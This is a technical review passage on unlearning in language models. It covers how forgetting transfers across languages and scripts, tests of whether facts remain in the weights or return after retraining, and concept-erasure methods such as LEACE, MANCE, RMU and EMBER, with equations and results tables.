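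This design makes the results easy to misread. Before any unlearning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 when asked in English to recall facts it had learned in English, but only 10 to 15 when asked in the other four languages. Unlearning in English then lowered its German score by 7 points, from a starting score of 11. The drop could mean that unlearning transferred weakly to German, or that it removed most of what the model could recall in German. A change this small is weak evidence for either reading.

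The informative results are those where the model answers in the language in which it learned the facts, because there the score has room to fall:

| Language of teaching and asking | Before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
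| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were taught in removed nearly all of them. Unlearning in English also lowered scores by 41 points on facts learned in German and 55 points on facts learned in Turkish, although the model had never seen those facts in English. It had no effect on facts learned in Chinese. Unlearning in German or Turkish lowered scores on facts learned in English by only 16 or 17 points.

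Xiang and colleagues conclude that a shared alphabet and a shared language family both help forgetting spread between languages. The case for the alphabet is stronger. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, was affected far more than Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses a different script. The author's name is presumably spelled the same, or nearly so, in English, German and Turkish questions, so training can act on that string in all three. However, the Turkish facts lost at least 16 points whichever language was used for unlearning, even Chinese, so they may have been easier to disturb.

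The large effect on Turkish is also surprising because the model scored only 11 when asked in English about facts it had learned in Turkish, so unlearning in English suppressed answers it could rarely give in English anyway. Xiang and colleagues suspected that the model could retrieve these facts from an English question but had trouble expressing them in English. They therefore asked in one language and told the model to answer in the language it had learned the fact in. Scores rose by 33 points for English questions about Turkish-taught facts, and by 61 points for German questions about English-taught ones. The more a pair of languages gained from this instruction, the more unlearning tended to spread between them (a correlation of 0.50).

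An English question can therefore draw out a fact that the model learned only from Turkish text. This fits the earlier evidence, from swaps inside running models, that languages share concepts. It also means that a low score in one language is poor evidence that the model has lost a fact in that language.

### Which layers change

Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. In the early and middle layers, each question's state stayed close to what it had been, and the states for an English question and its translations stayed almost as similar to each other as before. The clear differences appeared in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer.

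This would explain the incomplete transfer and the damage to languages that the training never used. If the shared middle layers still represent the author and the facts, and unlearning acts mainly on the step from those layers to an answer, then the result depends on how much of that step two languages share. Xiang and colleagues also recovered much of the suppressed knowledge in both models they studied.

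However, unlearning did change some of the model's states before the late layers, and it did not return the model to its original state. Xiang and colleagues plotted the states for each question along the two directions in which they varied most, for three versions of the model: before it learned the facts, after it learned them, and after unlearning. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning were already clearly different by layer 10. In every language, the unlearned model's states remained distinct from those of the model that had never learned the facts, even in the earliest layers. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that cosine similarity can't show whether the middle layers are still retrieving a fact.

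Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, compared the directions in weight space that their own method associated with the forgotten facts in each language. Removing the directions that all the languages shared harmed performance in every language, while removing the directions that remained for one language mainly affected that language. They also found that unlearning in several languages at once carried over better to a language they had left out. A fact thus seems to have a part shared across languages and a part tied to each language, and unlearning in a single language may remove that language's part while leaving much of the shared part.

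### One language in two alphabets

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, reported a cleaner test of surface form. Hindi speakers sometimes write their language in Latin letters, which changes nearly every token but not the words. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script.

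The test compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model that never learned the facts, and counts a pass when it finds no significant difference ($p > 0.1$). A pass may therefore mean only that the test did not detect a difference. A failure doesn't prove that the facts survived either, because a model damaged by unlearning also behaves differently from one that never learned them. In English, for example, gradient ascent left Llama 3 with no measurable ability on anything, and it failed the test badly. Still, changing the alphabet changed the outcome, and a developer who had tested only the Latin version would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

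Lizzo and Heck argue that a claim to have removed private information should list the kinds of input used to test it, such as paraphrases, translations, other scripts and images. No such list can be complete, but it would at least stop readers from assuming that a good result on English questions holds generally.

### When forgetting should stop at a language

Researchers usually want forgetting to work in every language. Shao and colleagues also considered the opposite case, in which a model should stop answering in one language but continue in the others. They treat this as a test of whether developers can control how far forgetting spreads, and don't claim that it deletes anything.

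They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about recent events in ten languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Because the model had learned each fact in every language, its scores started high enough in all of them for a drop to be measurable. Each fact to forget was paired with a similar one to keep. For example, a model made to forget Hurricane Helene should still know about Hurricane Milton, which struck in the same season.

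The next table shows the results when the goal was to make the model forget facts in all languages. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. "Other languages" means those not used for unlearning. The second row shows a model that never learned those facts.

| Model | Forget: same language | Forget: other languages | Keep: same language | Keep: other languages |
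|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores in other languages stayed higher than in the language of unlearning. But the average scores in those other languages were still lower than those of the model that had never learned the facts, so there was little left to forget. Unlearning did fail to carry over in some cases. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left 0.01 in Bengali.

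The damage to similar facts is the larger problem. NPO preserved them almost perfectly in the language where it had a retain set, but their score fell by half in the other nine. In those languages, the drop on facts the model should have kept was more than half as large as the drop on facts it was meant to forget. This may partly explain why the forgetting spread so much further here than in the study by Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, who also taught their facts in ten languages. The two studies used different models and facts, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

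All six methods failed by a wide margin when the goal was to forget in one language only. Scores for the same facts in other languages should have stayed at 0.81, but the best method left them at 0.18. The harm could fail to show up on a general test of reading comprehension. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on such a test fell only from 81% to 79%, while its score on the similar facts in the language of unlearning fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

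Shao and colleagues also told their unlearned models to answer in a different language from the question. Scores fell, whereas Xiang and colleagues had seen them rise in models that had not yet unlearned anything. The most likely reason is that Xiang's instruction had each model answer in the only language in which it had learned the fact. Shao's models had learned every fact in all ten languages, so switching made the task harder without helping them recall anything more.

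## Traces left in the weights and tests of relearning

If a model gives no facts about Harry Potter in any wording, format or language, that is still weak evidence that the facts have been removed from its weights. Xiang and colleagues, for example, found that unlearning mainly changed the layers that prepare an answer.

Suppose a model no longer answers "Hogwarts" when someone asks where Harry Potter went to school. The fact may be deleted, so that nothing in the weights favours Hogwarts over an invented school. It may be disconnected, so that the weights still store it but the question no longer triggers its retrieval. Or it may be outweighed, so that the model still retrieves "Hogwarts" but other neurons now suppress that answer. The replies look the same in all three cases, but further training could bring back a disconnected or outweighed fact without teaching it again.

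### Reading a concept from the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built a benchmark called ConceptVectors to check the weights directly. It uses the second matrix of each MLP layer, the one that ROME edits. If $m_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is that neuron's column of the matrix, the layer's output is

$$o=\sum_j m_j v_j.$$

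Each neuron $j$ adds its own fixed vector $v_j$ in proportion to its activity. Applying the logit lens to $v_j$ shows which tokens the neuron promotes. For one vector, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 of these vectors. Hong, Yu and colleagues filtered out 30% of them, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed one concept, and reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand. A list of related tokens doesn't prove that the model uses the vector, so they added random noise to each candidate and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and left the answers about the other five similar. This test ruled out 19% of the candidates in Llama and 27% in OLMo, leaving 285 vectors in total.

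They then applied standard unlearning methods to these concepts. The table gives the results for Llama. The first column is the overlap between a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The other two columns show how closely the model's answers after unlearning matched its original answers, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
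|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| Damaging the one vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

An overlap of 0.98 means only about two of the 200 tokens changed. The unlearning methods therefore barely changed the vectors, but they changed answers about unrelated concepts nearly as much as answers about the target concept.

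Damaging the vector was much more selective, but many answers about the concept stayed close to the originals, so the rest of the model must hold much of the knowledge. The benchmark covers only MLP layers and concepts that have their own clear vector. An unchanged vector is good evidence that the concept hasn't been fully removed, but a change in the vector isn't enough to show that it has.

The vectors also depend partly on language. When Hong, Yu and colleagues asked the questions in a language with little training text, the average activity of ten concept vectors in the original Llama fell from 2.50 to 1.51. They suggest that other languages may use somewhat different vectors for the same topic.

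### Deleted, disconnected or outweighed

For English questions, the activity of those ten vectors fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO. Gradient difference left them 86% as active as before, which suggests that something else was outweighing them. The larger fall after DPO looks more like partial disconnection. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's training, mostly raised the activity again, but they raised it by similar amounts in the original model. This weakens Hong, Yu and colleagues' interpretation that jailbreaks undo the suppression.

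To find which changes produce the silence, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. They measured recovery as

$$\mathrm{KRS}=1-\frac{\text{loss after restoring}}{\text{loss before restoring}},$$

where the loss is the squared difference from the original model's token scores. Restoring the vectors $v_j$ gave a score below 0.001 whichever layers they chose. Restoring the neuron activities $m_j$ in only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. The vectors still in the unlearned model were therefore good enough to produce the old answers once the neurons fired in the old pattern. This probably overstates how much knowledge was left, because activities copied from the original model's last layers bring information about the answer with them.

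Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for signs that unlearning outweighs knowledge instead of deleting it. They estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the answer's probability. Deleting the knowledge should have shrunk the positive influences, but in most of their models the main change was that negative influences grew. Gradients only predict the effect of small changes, so switching off the newly negative neurons would be a stronger test.

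Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested whether a fact is still present in the unlearned model's hidden states. They copied those states into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the answer. Let $b_\ell$ be the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability at layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ the fall when the states come from a model that never learned the fact. Using only layers where $a_\ell$ exceeds a small threshold, their score is

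$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell \min\{\max(b_\ell,0),\,a_\ell\}}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}.$$

The score is 0 if the original model can still recover the fact from the copied states, and 1 if those states are no more useful than those of the model that was never taught the fact. It separated models that had learned a set of facts from models that had not with an AUC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. In one example, the answer "historical fiction" was 80% erased according to the logit lens but 21% erased according to this score. Unlearning had changed the states enough that the lens overestimated the erasure, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

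A high score is harder to interpret, since a model that stores a fact but fails to retrieve it could have the same hidden states as a model that never learned it. Different observations are therefore needed for each pair of outcomes:

| To distinguish | Observation |
|---|---|
| Deleted from disconnected | Restore the old neuron activities but keep the unlearned weights. The answer returns only if the weights still store it. |
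| Deleted from outweighed | Copy the unlearned model's middle states into the original model. They support the answer only if the unlearned model still retrieves it. |
| Disconnected from outweighed | Check whether the neurons that carry the fact respond to the question. They are quiet if it is disconnected and active if it is outweighed. |

One model can show a mixture of these. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model trained to reply "I don't know". Its average score was 0.62 on yes/no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, such as names and book titles.

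### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining can also reveal whether a model retains facts that were meant to be removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that cannot be worked out from the first set, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Testing on the same facts would reveal little, because retraining teaches them again. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, the model must have kept some information about them.

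They define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance variation. Writing $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process, this means that the mutual information is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

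Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the untouched facts serves as an estimate.

Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained Llama 3 8B on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They compared three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on text about the forget set. For facts learned in the model's original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That percentage includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but guessing alone would produce a much lower one.

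Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then had it unlearn them. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that knowledge had survived those two methods. Many tests of unlearning, including most cross-lingual ones, use facts added by fine-tuning, so they may make removal look easier than it is for something like Harry Potter.

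They also checked that the test can detect facts known to be present. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that are hidden in separate places in the model, since exposing one might not expose the rest.

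### Networks small enough to read

In a large model, nobody knows exactly which weights store a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks in which the stored knowledge is visible. Each network learned to recognise when a logical formula was true, such as

$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\vee(x_5\wedge x_6\wedge x_7\wedge x_8).$$

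Each bracketed clause stands for a concept. Some neurons develop large weights for the variables in a clause and detect it, while others suppress false positives. Researchers can read the clauses from the first layer's weights.

Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways. In gradient ascent, they trained the network against detecting the clause. In the task-vector method, they trained a copy to detect it better and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. In distillation, they trained a student network to imitate the original using only examples without the clause. They chose settings that eliminated detection of the removed clause but preserved detection of the others, then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows the median number of epochs before a network again detected the removed clause 80% of the time. Weight change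 is the cosine distance for the detecting neurons, where 0 means no change in direction.

| Method | Weight change | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | none recovered |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer responded to the clause, but the clause was still clearly present in its weights. Training on other clauses was often enough to restore the response. The distilled network had a completely different structure and recovered only when Kodama and colleagues trained it on the removed clause alone.

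They also asked whether retraining reverses the unlearning or merely disturbs it. For each neuron and clause, 91–100% of the weight change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during unlearning, and they concluded that retraining reverses it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line. All the variables in a clause also play the same role, so their weights might move together under many kinds of training. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, where one fact may depend on many others.

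### Could related knowledge explain the recovery?

Even the distilled network learned the removed clause in 17 epochs, so fast relearning is hard to interpret without a comparison. A language model with Harry Potter removed would still contain information about boarding schools, wizards and English names, and could learn the novels faster than a model with none of that information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes a related objection, that fine-tuning can put new information into the model being tested.

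Testing on independent facts answers much of this concern, especially when researchers give the same retraining to a model that was never taught those facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentences about different people in the same format restored forgotten answers, but sentences about the same people in a different format did not. Researchers using an earlier benchmark had concluded that topic mattered most. If the newer result holds generally, unlearning often suppresses a form of answer more than knowledge of a subject.

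In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the model that had seen Korean before learned it much faster. A fresh network trained to imitate the English-only model had no such advantage. Since the outputs had been nearly identical, the extra speed must have come from something in the old weights, though that could have been general skill with Korean text as well as particular knowledge.

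For single facts, the best control comes from *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026). For each invented fact, one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the correct answer, another saw the same name and answer words without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All versions then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. When Zhou taught the correct facts again, the odds of the right answer initially rose about 19% more in the version that had learned them than in the version that had seen only the words. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the difference.

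This is good evidence that a remnant of the particular fact survived, but its effect was modest. Relearning the fact took about 18% fewer training steps than learning a completely new one. The forgetting was also incomplete, although the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model could still recall. The model forgot because it learned other things, not because of deliberate unlearning.

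Slow relearning isn't proof of deletion either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) made a network forget rules of an artificial grammar by fine-tuning it on text that didn't use them. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the rules. The paper attributes this to stronger suppression, which takes more training steps to undo.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, covered 398 models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The researchers asked about an author without giving the name and used a refined logit lens to check whether part of the name ranked among the top ten tokens inside the model, even though the model didn't output it. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never learned about those authors. The unlearning method NPO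 did best, with fewer than half of its models exceeding that baseline.

Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They subtracted whatever recovery the never-taught model showed after the same retraining. Models with more internal traces recovered faster (a rank correlation of −0.70 between traces and the number of retraining steps) and somewhat more fully (0.35). But the traces did not predict which facts would return (the AUC was 0.504, close to chance). They suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route shared by many facts, so retraining on a few can reopen it for the rest.

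They also trained a model to lower its audit score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the facts harder for the audit to detect, but had not made the model forget them any more thoroughly.

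## Methods that try to erase the concept itself

Ordinary unlearning trains a model against a list of sentences or answers. Other methods try to find the concept inside the model and remove it there, which should also cover phrasings that aren't on the list. For one narrow version of this task, researchers can prove that the removal worked.

### A removal with a proof

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to change hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect a concept. Let $X$ be the hidden state for a random passage, and let $Z$ be 1 if the passage is about Harry Potter and 0 if it isn't. Their condition is

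$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0,$$

which means that every number in the state has zero covariance with the label. When this holds, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess that ignores the state. If any covariance remains, some linear classifier can.

The proof is short. For a yes/no label,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=P(Z=1)\,\big(\mathbb E[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[X]\big),$$

so zero covariance means that passages about Harry Potter and all other passages have the same average state. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average state. With a convex loss $\mathcal L$, such as the usual cross-entropy, spreading the outputs around their average can only raise the expected loss. Therefore

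$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(b+w^\top X,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(b+w^\top \mathbb E[X],\,Z)\big],$$

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess.

To meet the condition, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes each state $x$ to

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb E[X]).$$

It subtracts the average state, rescales the result so that the states vary equally in all directions ($W$), and keeps only the part that covaries with the label ($P$). It then undoes the rescaling ($W^{+}$) and subtracts what is left from the original state. For a yes/no concept, with $c=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the states, the formula simplifies to

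$$r(x)=x-\alpha(x)\,c,\qquad \alpha(x)=\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb E[X])}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}.$$

The fraction measures how much of the concept's direction the state contains, and it has the same form as the one that gives another key's share of a ROME edit. Of all linear edits that satisfy the condition, this one changes the states least in average squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the edit removes at most one direction for a yes/no concept.

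LEACE's guarantee covers prediction loss but not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still do better than chance on AUC after erasure. For example, if a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three passages about Harry Potter and 0 for every other passage, both groups average 0, but two of the three Harry Potter passages score below all the passages in the other group.

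### Four points that defeat it

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Passages with the concept have the states $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, those without it have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and all four states are equally common. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so the state has zero covariance with the concept and LEACE changes nothing. But the product $x_1x_2$ is still 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

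A language model could use this information as easily as a researcher could. Two neurons in an MLP layer are enough to compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|,$$

which is 2 with the concept and 0 without it. The next layer would then have a number from which even a linear probe could read the concept. Belrose and colleagues apply their edit at every layer in turn, which would catch this particular case, but only after the model had already used the concept inside one layer.

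Protecting against non-linear classifiers is much harder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) could stop a chosen type of non-linear classifier from finding a concept, but other types still found it. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a small neural network to detect the concept, moves each state in the direction that weakens the detection, and periodically retrains the network to find what remains. It moves a state only in directions in which nearby states from ordinary text vary, because a state unlike any the model normally produces may lose other information too.

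The strongest version of MANCE first applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the covariances of the two groups differ most. On the four points, that second step would hide the concept by deleting both dimensions, leaving nothing. Real states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so removing two more does little damage. Across 119 tests on text and images, this version gave the best results so far for non-linear erasure. However, the tests only show that particular probes failed, and a different probe might succeed.

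Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually reduce a measure of statistical dependence between a model's states and a concept, including non-linear dependence, and track how much other information is lost. More capable models, whose states separate concepts better, lost less. But Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator can change the number of dimensions in the states, in which case a developer can't put the edited states back into the model.

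### Whether erasure has to cost anything

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim that developers can erase harmful concepts without degrading a model's other abilities in linear settings, but not in general. For the general case, they present a theorem that any edit making the state fully independent of the concept distorts the states more than replacing them all with their average would, unless the edit gives every passage the same state. If this were true, the least damaging way to erase a concept completely would be to replace every state with the average, which would also erase all other information in the states.

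The four points are a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Keeping $x_1$ and setting $x_2$ to zero turns every state into $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. Each is equally likely with or without the concept, so the new state carries no information about it. The average squared distortion is 1, whereas replacing every state with $(0,0)$ gives 2. The linear half of the claim is also too strong, because LEACE guarantees only the smallest change that meets its condition, and that change can still remove something useful.

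*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a sounder limit. For a finite set of possible states, each of which either has the concept $A$ or lacks it, an edited state $X'$ that contains no information about $A$ satisfies

$$I(X';X)\le H(X\mid A).$$

The left side is the information the edited state retains about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original state that remains once $A$ is known. The four points contain 2 bits of information and the concept accounts for 1, so the edited state can retain at most 1 bit, which it does by keeping $x_1$.

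For any yes/no concept, this limit requires losing at most 1 bit, far less than a real hidden state holds. But the limit isn't always reachable, and counting bits doesn't show which information survives. In the example, the edit destroys whatever the later layers did with $x_2$.

The practical worry behind the theorem therefore remains, even though the theorem fails. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, a later version of the paper, explains that harmful and benign concepts can become entangled inside a model. In both versions, Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the model to name any unsafe concept in a request before it answers. This should gather the concept into a simpler, more linear form that existing methods can remove.

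### Choosing a target in a language model

LEACE edits a model's internal states while it runs but doesn't change its weights. A developer who releases the weights needs a method that makes a lasting change to them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes three such methods, RMU, CRISP and PISCES, and *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) describes a fourth, ELM.

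| Method | Target inside the model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | The hidden states that passages about the concept produce | Training pushes these states towards random vectors and holds the states for neutral text in place |
| ELM | Text that the model itself classifies as belonging to the concept | Training makes small, low-rank weight changes so that the output probabilities match a distribution based on that classification |
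| CRISP | Sparse autoencoder features that are strongly active on the concept's passages but not on neutral ones | Training suppresses those features on the concept's passages |
| PISCES | Sparse autoencoder features for the concept | A direct edit to the MLP weights, without training |

RMU has the broadest target, because the model's states for a set of Harry Potter passages also reflect that the passages are English, narrative and about children. Training on the neutral text has to preserve all of that. CRISP and PISCES have narrower targets, but they depend on features that each represent one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that many features respond about equally to different senses of a word, so suppressing a feature for Harry the wizard could also affect how the model represents Prince Harry.

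ELM relies on the model's knowledge of what belongs to the concept, so in principle it could cover an allusion such as "the boy who lived" if the model links the phrase to the concept. PISCES mainly stops a model from writing about the concept. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to select the right answer.

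### EMBER and the token embeddings

RMU, CRISP and PISCES all act on MLP layers. Suslik and colleagues suspected that concepts survive partly because these methods don't change the token embeddings. Their method, EMBER (short for embedding erasure), tries to subtract only the part of the embedding of "Harry" that concerns Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich had considered replacing the whole embedding with that of another name.

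They begin with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from the rest of English Wikipedia. They collect the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences as the columns of a matrix and approximate it as a product of two smaller ones:

$$E^\top\approx ZY.$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction in the embedding space, called an embedding feature. The entry $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the embedding of token $t$. For each feature, the method keeps only the largest 1% of these amounts and sets the others to zero, so a feature describes what a small group of tokens has in common. One feature might link "Hogwarts", "wand" and "Harry", and another might link "Harry" to other English first names.

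Next they look for the features that belong to the concept. Let $T_C$ be the tokens that occur only in the concept's sentences and $T_N$ those that occur only in the neutral ones. Each feature gets the score

$$\rho_i=\frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t\in T_C}|Y_{i,t}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t\in T_N}|Y_{i,t}|},$$

which is high if the feature appears mainly in the concept's tokens. A language model then checks whether the tokens of each high-scoring feature really fit the concept. For the set $F_C$ of features that pass, the last step is

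$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i.$$

The edit changes only tokens in $T_C$ that contain at least one of the selected features. If the embedding of "Harry" were three parts first name, two parts royalty and one part Hogwarts, setting $\delta=1$ would remove the Hogwarts part and keep the rest. Setting $\delta=2$ would leave minus one part Hogwarts, which pushes the token away from the novels. Suslik and colleagues found that values of $\delta$ above 1 often worked better.

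They tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens for any concept on Gemma and 174 on Llama, or 0.14% of Llama's vocabulary. They also combined EMBER with other methods, including SNMF, their own edit to MLP weights. EMBER and SNMF together form their full pipeline. The table shows Llama's average accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. "After relearning" means after further training on a few paragraphs about the concept.

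| Method | Concept | Concept after relearning | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | – | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy that RMU alone had removed, although RMU had appeared completely successful beforehand. With the full pipeline, accuracy rose by only about 6 points. The pipeline's advantage was smaller on Gemma, where accuracy also rose by about 6 points but started at 37.7%. It ended near 44%, compared with 55–56% for RMU and CRISP alone and 42% for CRISP with EMBER.

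EMBER did less well on open-ended questions. Adding it to RMU on Llama raised accuracy about the concept from 4.2% to 8.1%, and adding it to CRISP raised accuracy from 4.8% to 10.8%. In exchange, the models kept more of their knowledge of similar topics. All four concept scores are far below the original 67.1%.

### Harry Potter without Prince Harry

After the full pipeline had removed Harry Potter from Gemma, Suslik and colleagues asked the model about Prince Harry, and it correctly began to describe the Duke of Sussex. When they asked who the main character in Harry Potter was, it asked for more context. "Harry" was one of the edited tokens, so the altered embedding still worked for the prince. A removal should produce this contrast, but this is only one pair of questions.

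Removing Valentine's Day from Llama caused more side effects. The model could still describe the scent of a rose, but when asked to define romance, it described a style of music instead of a feeling. When asked to suggest a romantic film, it fell into a repetitive loop. Across the 18 concepts, incoherent answers were most common for tokens that occur mainly in text about the concept. Methods that leave the embeddings unchanged showed the same pattern, so EMBER can't be the only cause.

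Suslik and colleagues conclude that token embeddings hold part of the knowledge. Their best evidence is that EMBER, used alone, lowered Llama's accuracy on the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8% without changing any MLP layer. This fits Barenholtz's finding that fixed word vectors contain a good deal of information about the world. If "Hogwarts" has an embedding close to the one for "wand", some of the concept is present before the model has processed anything.

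But EMBER may have only cut off access to facts that are still in the MLP layers. Gemma's request for context looks more like a failure to recognise the name "Harry Potter" than a sign of missing information about the plot. Putting the original embeddings back and repeating the question would help to show whether the facts are still there.

One of the controls also suggests that EMBER does more than remove information. Replacing each edited embedding with the average of the whole vocabulary removes everything specific to that token, yet Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% after EMBER. If EMBER only removed information, it should not lower accuracy more than removing all of it does. A likely reason is the over-subtraction, which pushes the token away from Hogwarts and may mislead the model. With an averaged embedding, the model can still guess the name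 from the rest of the question.

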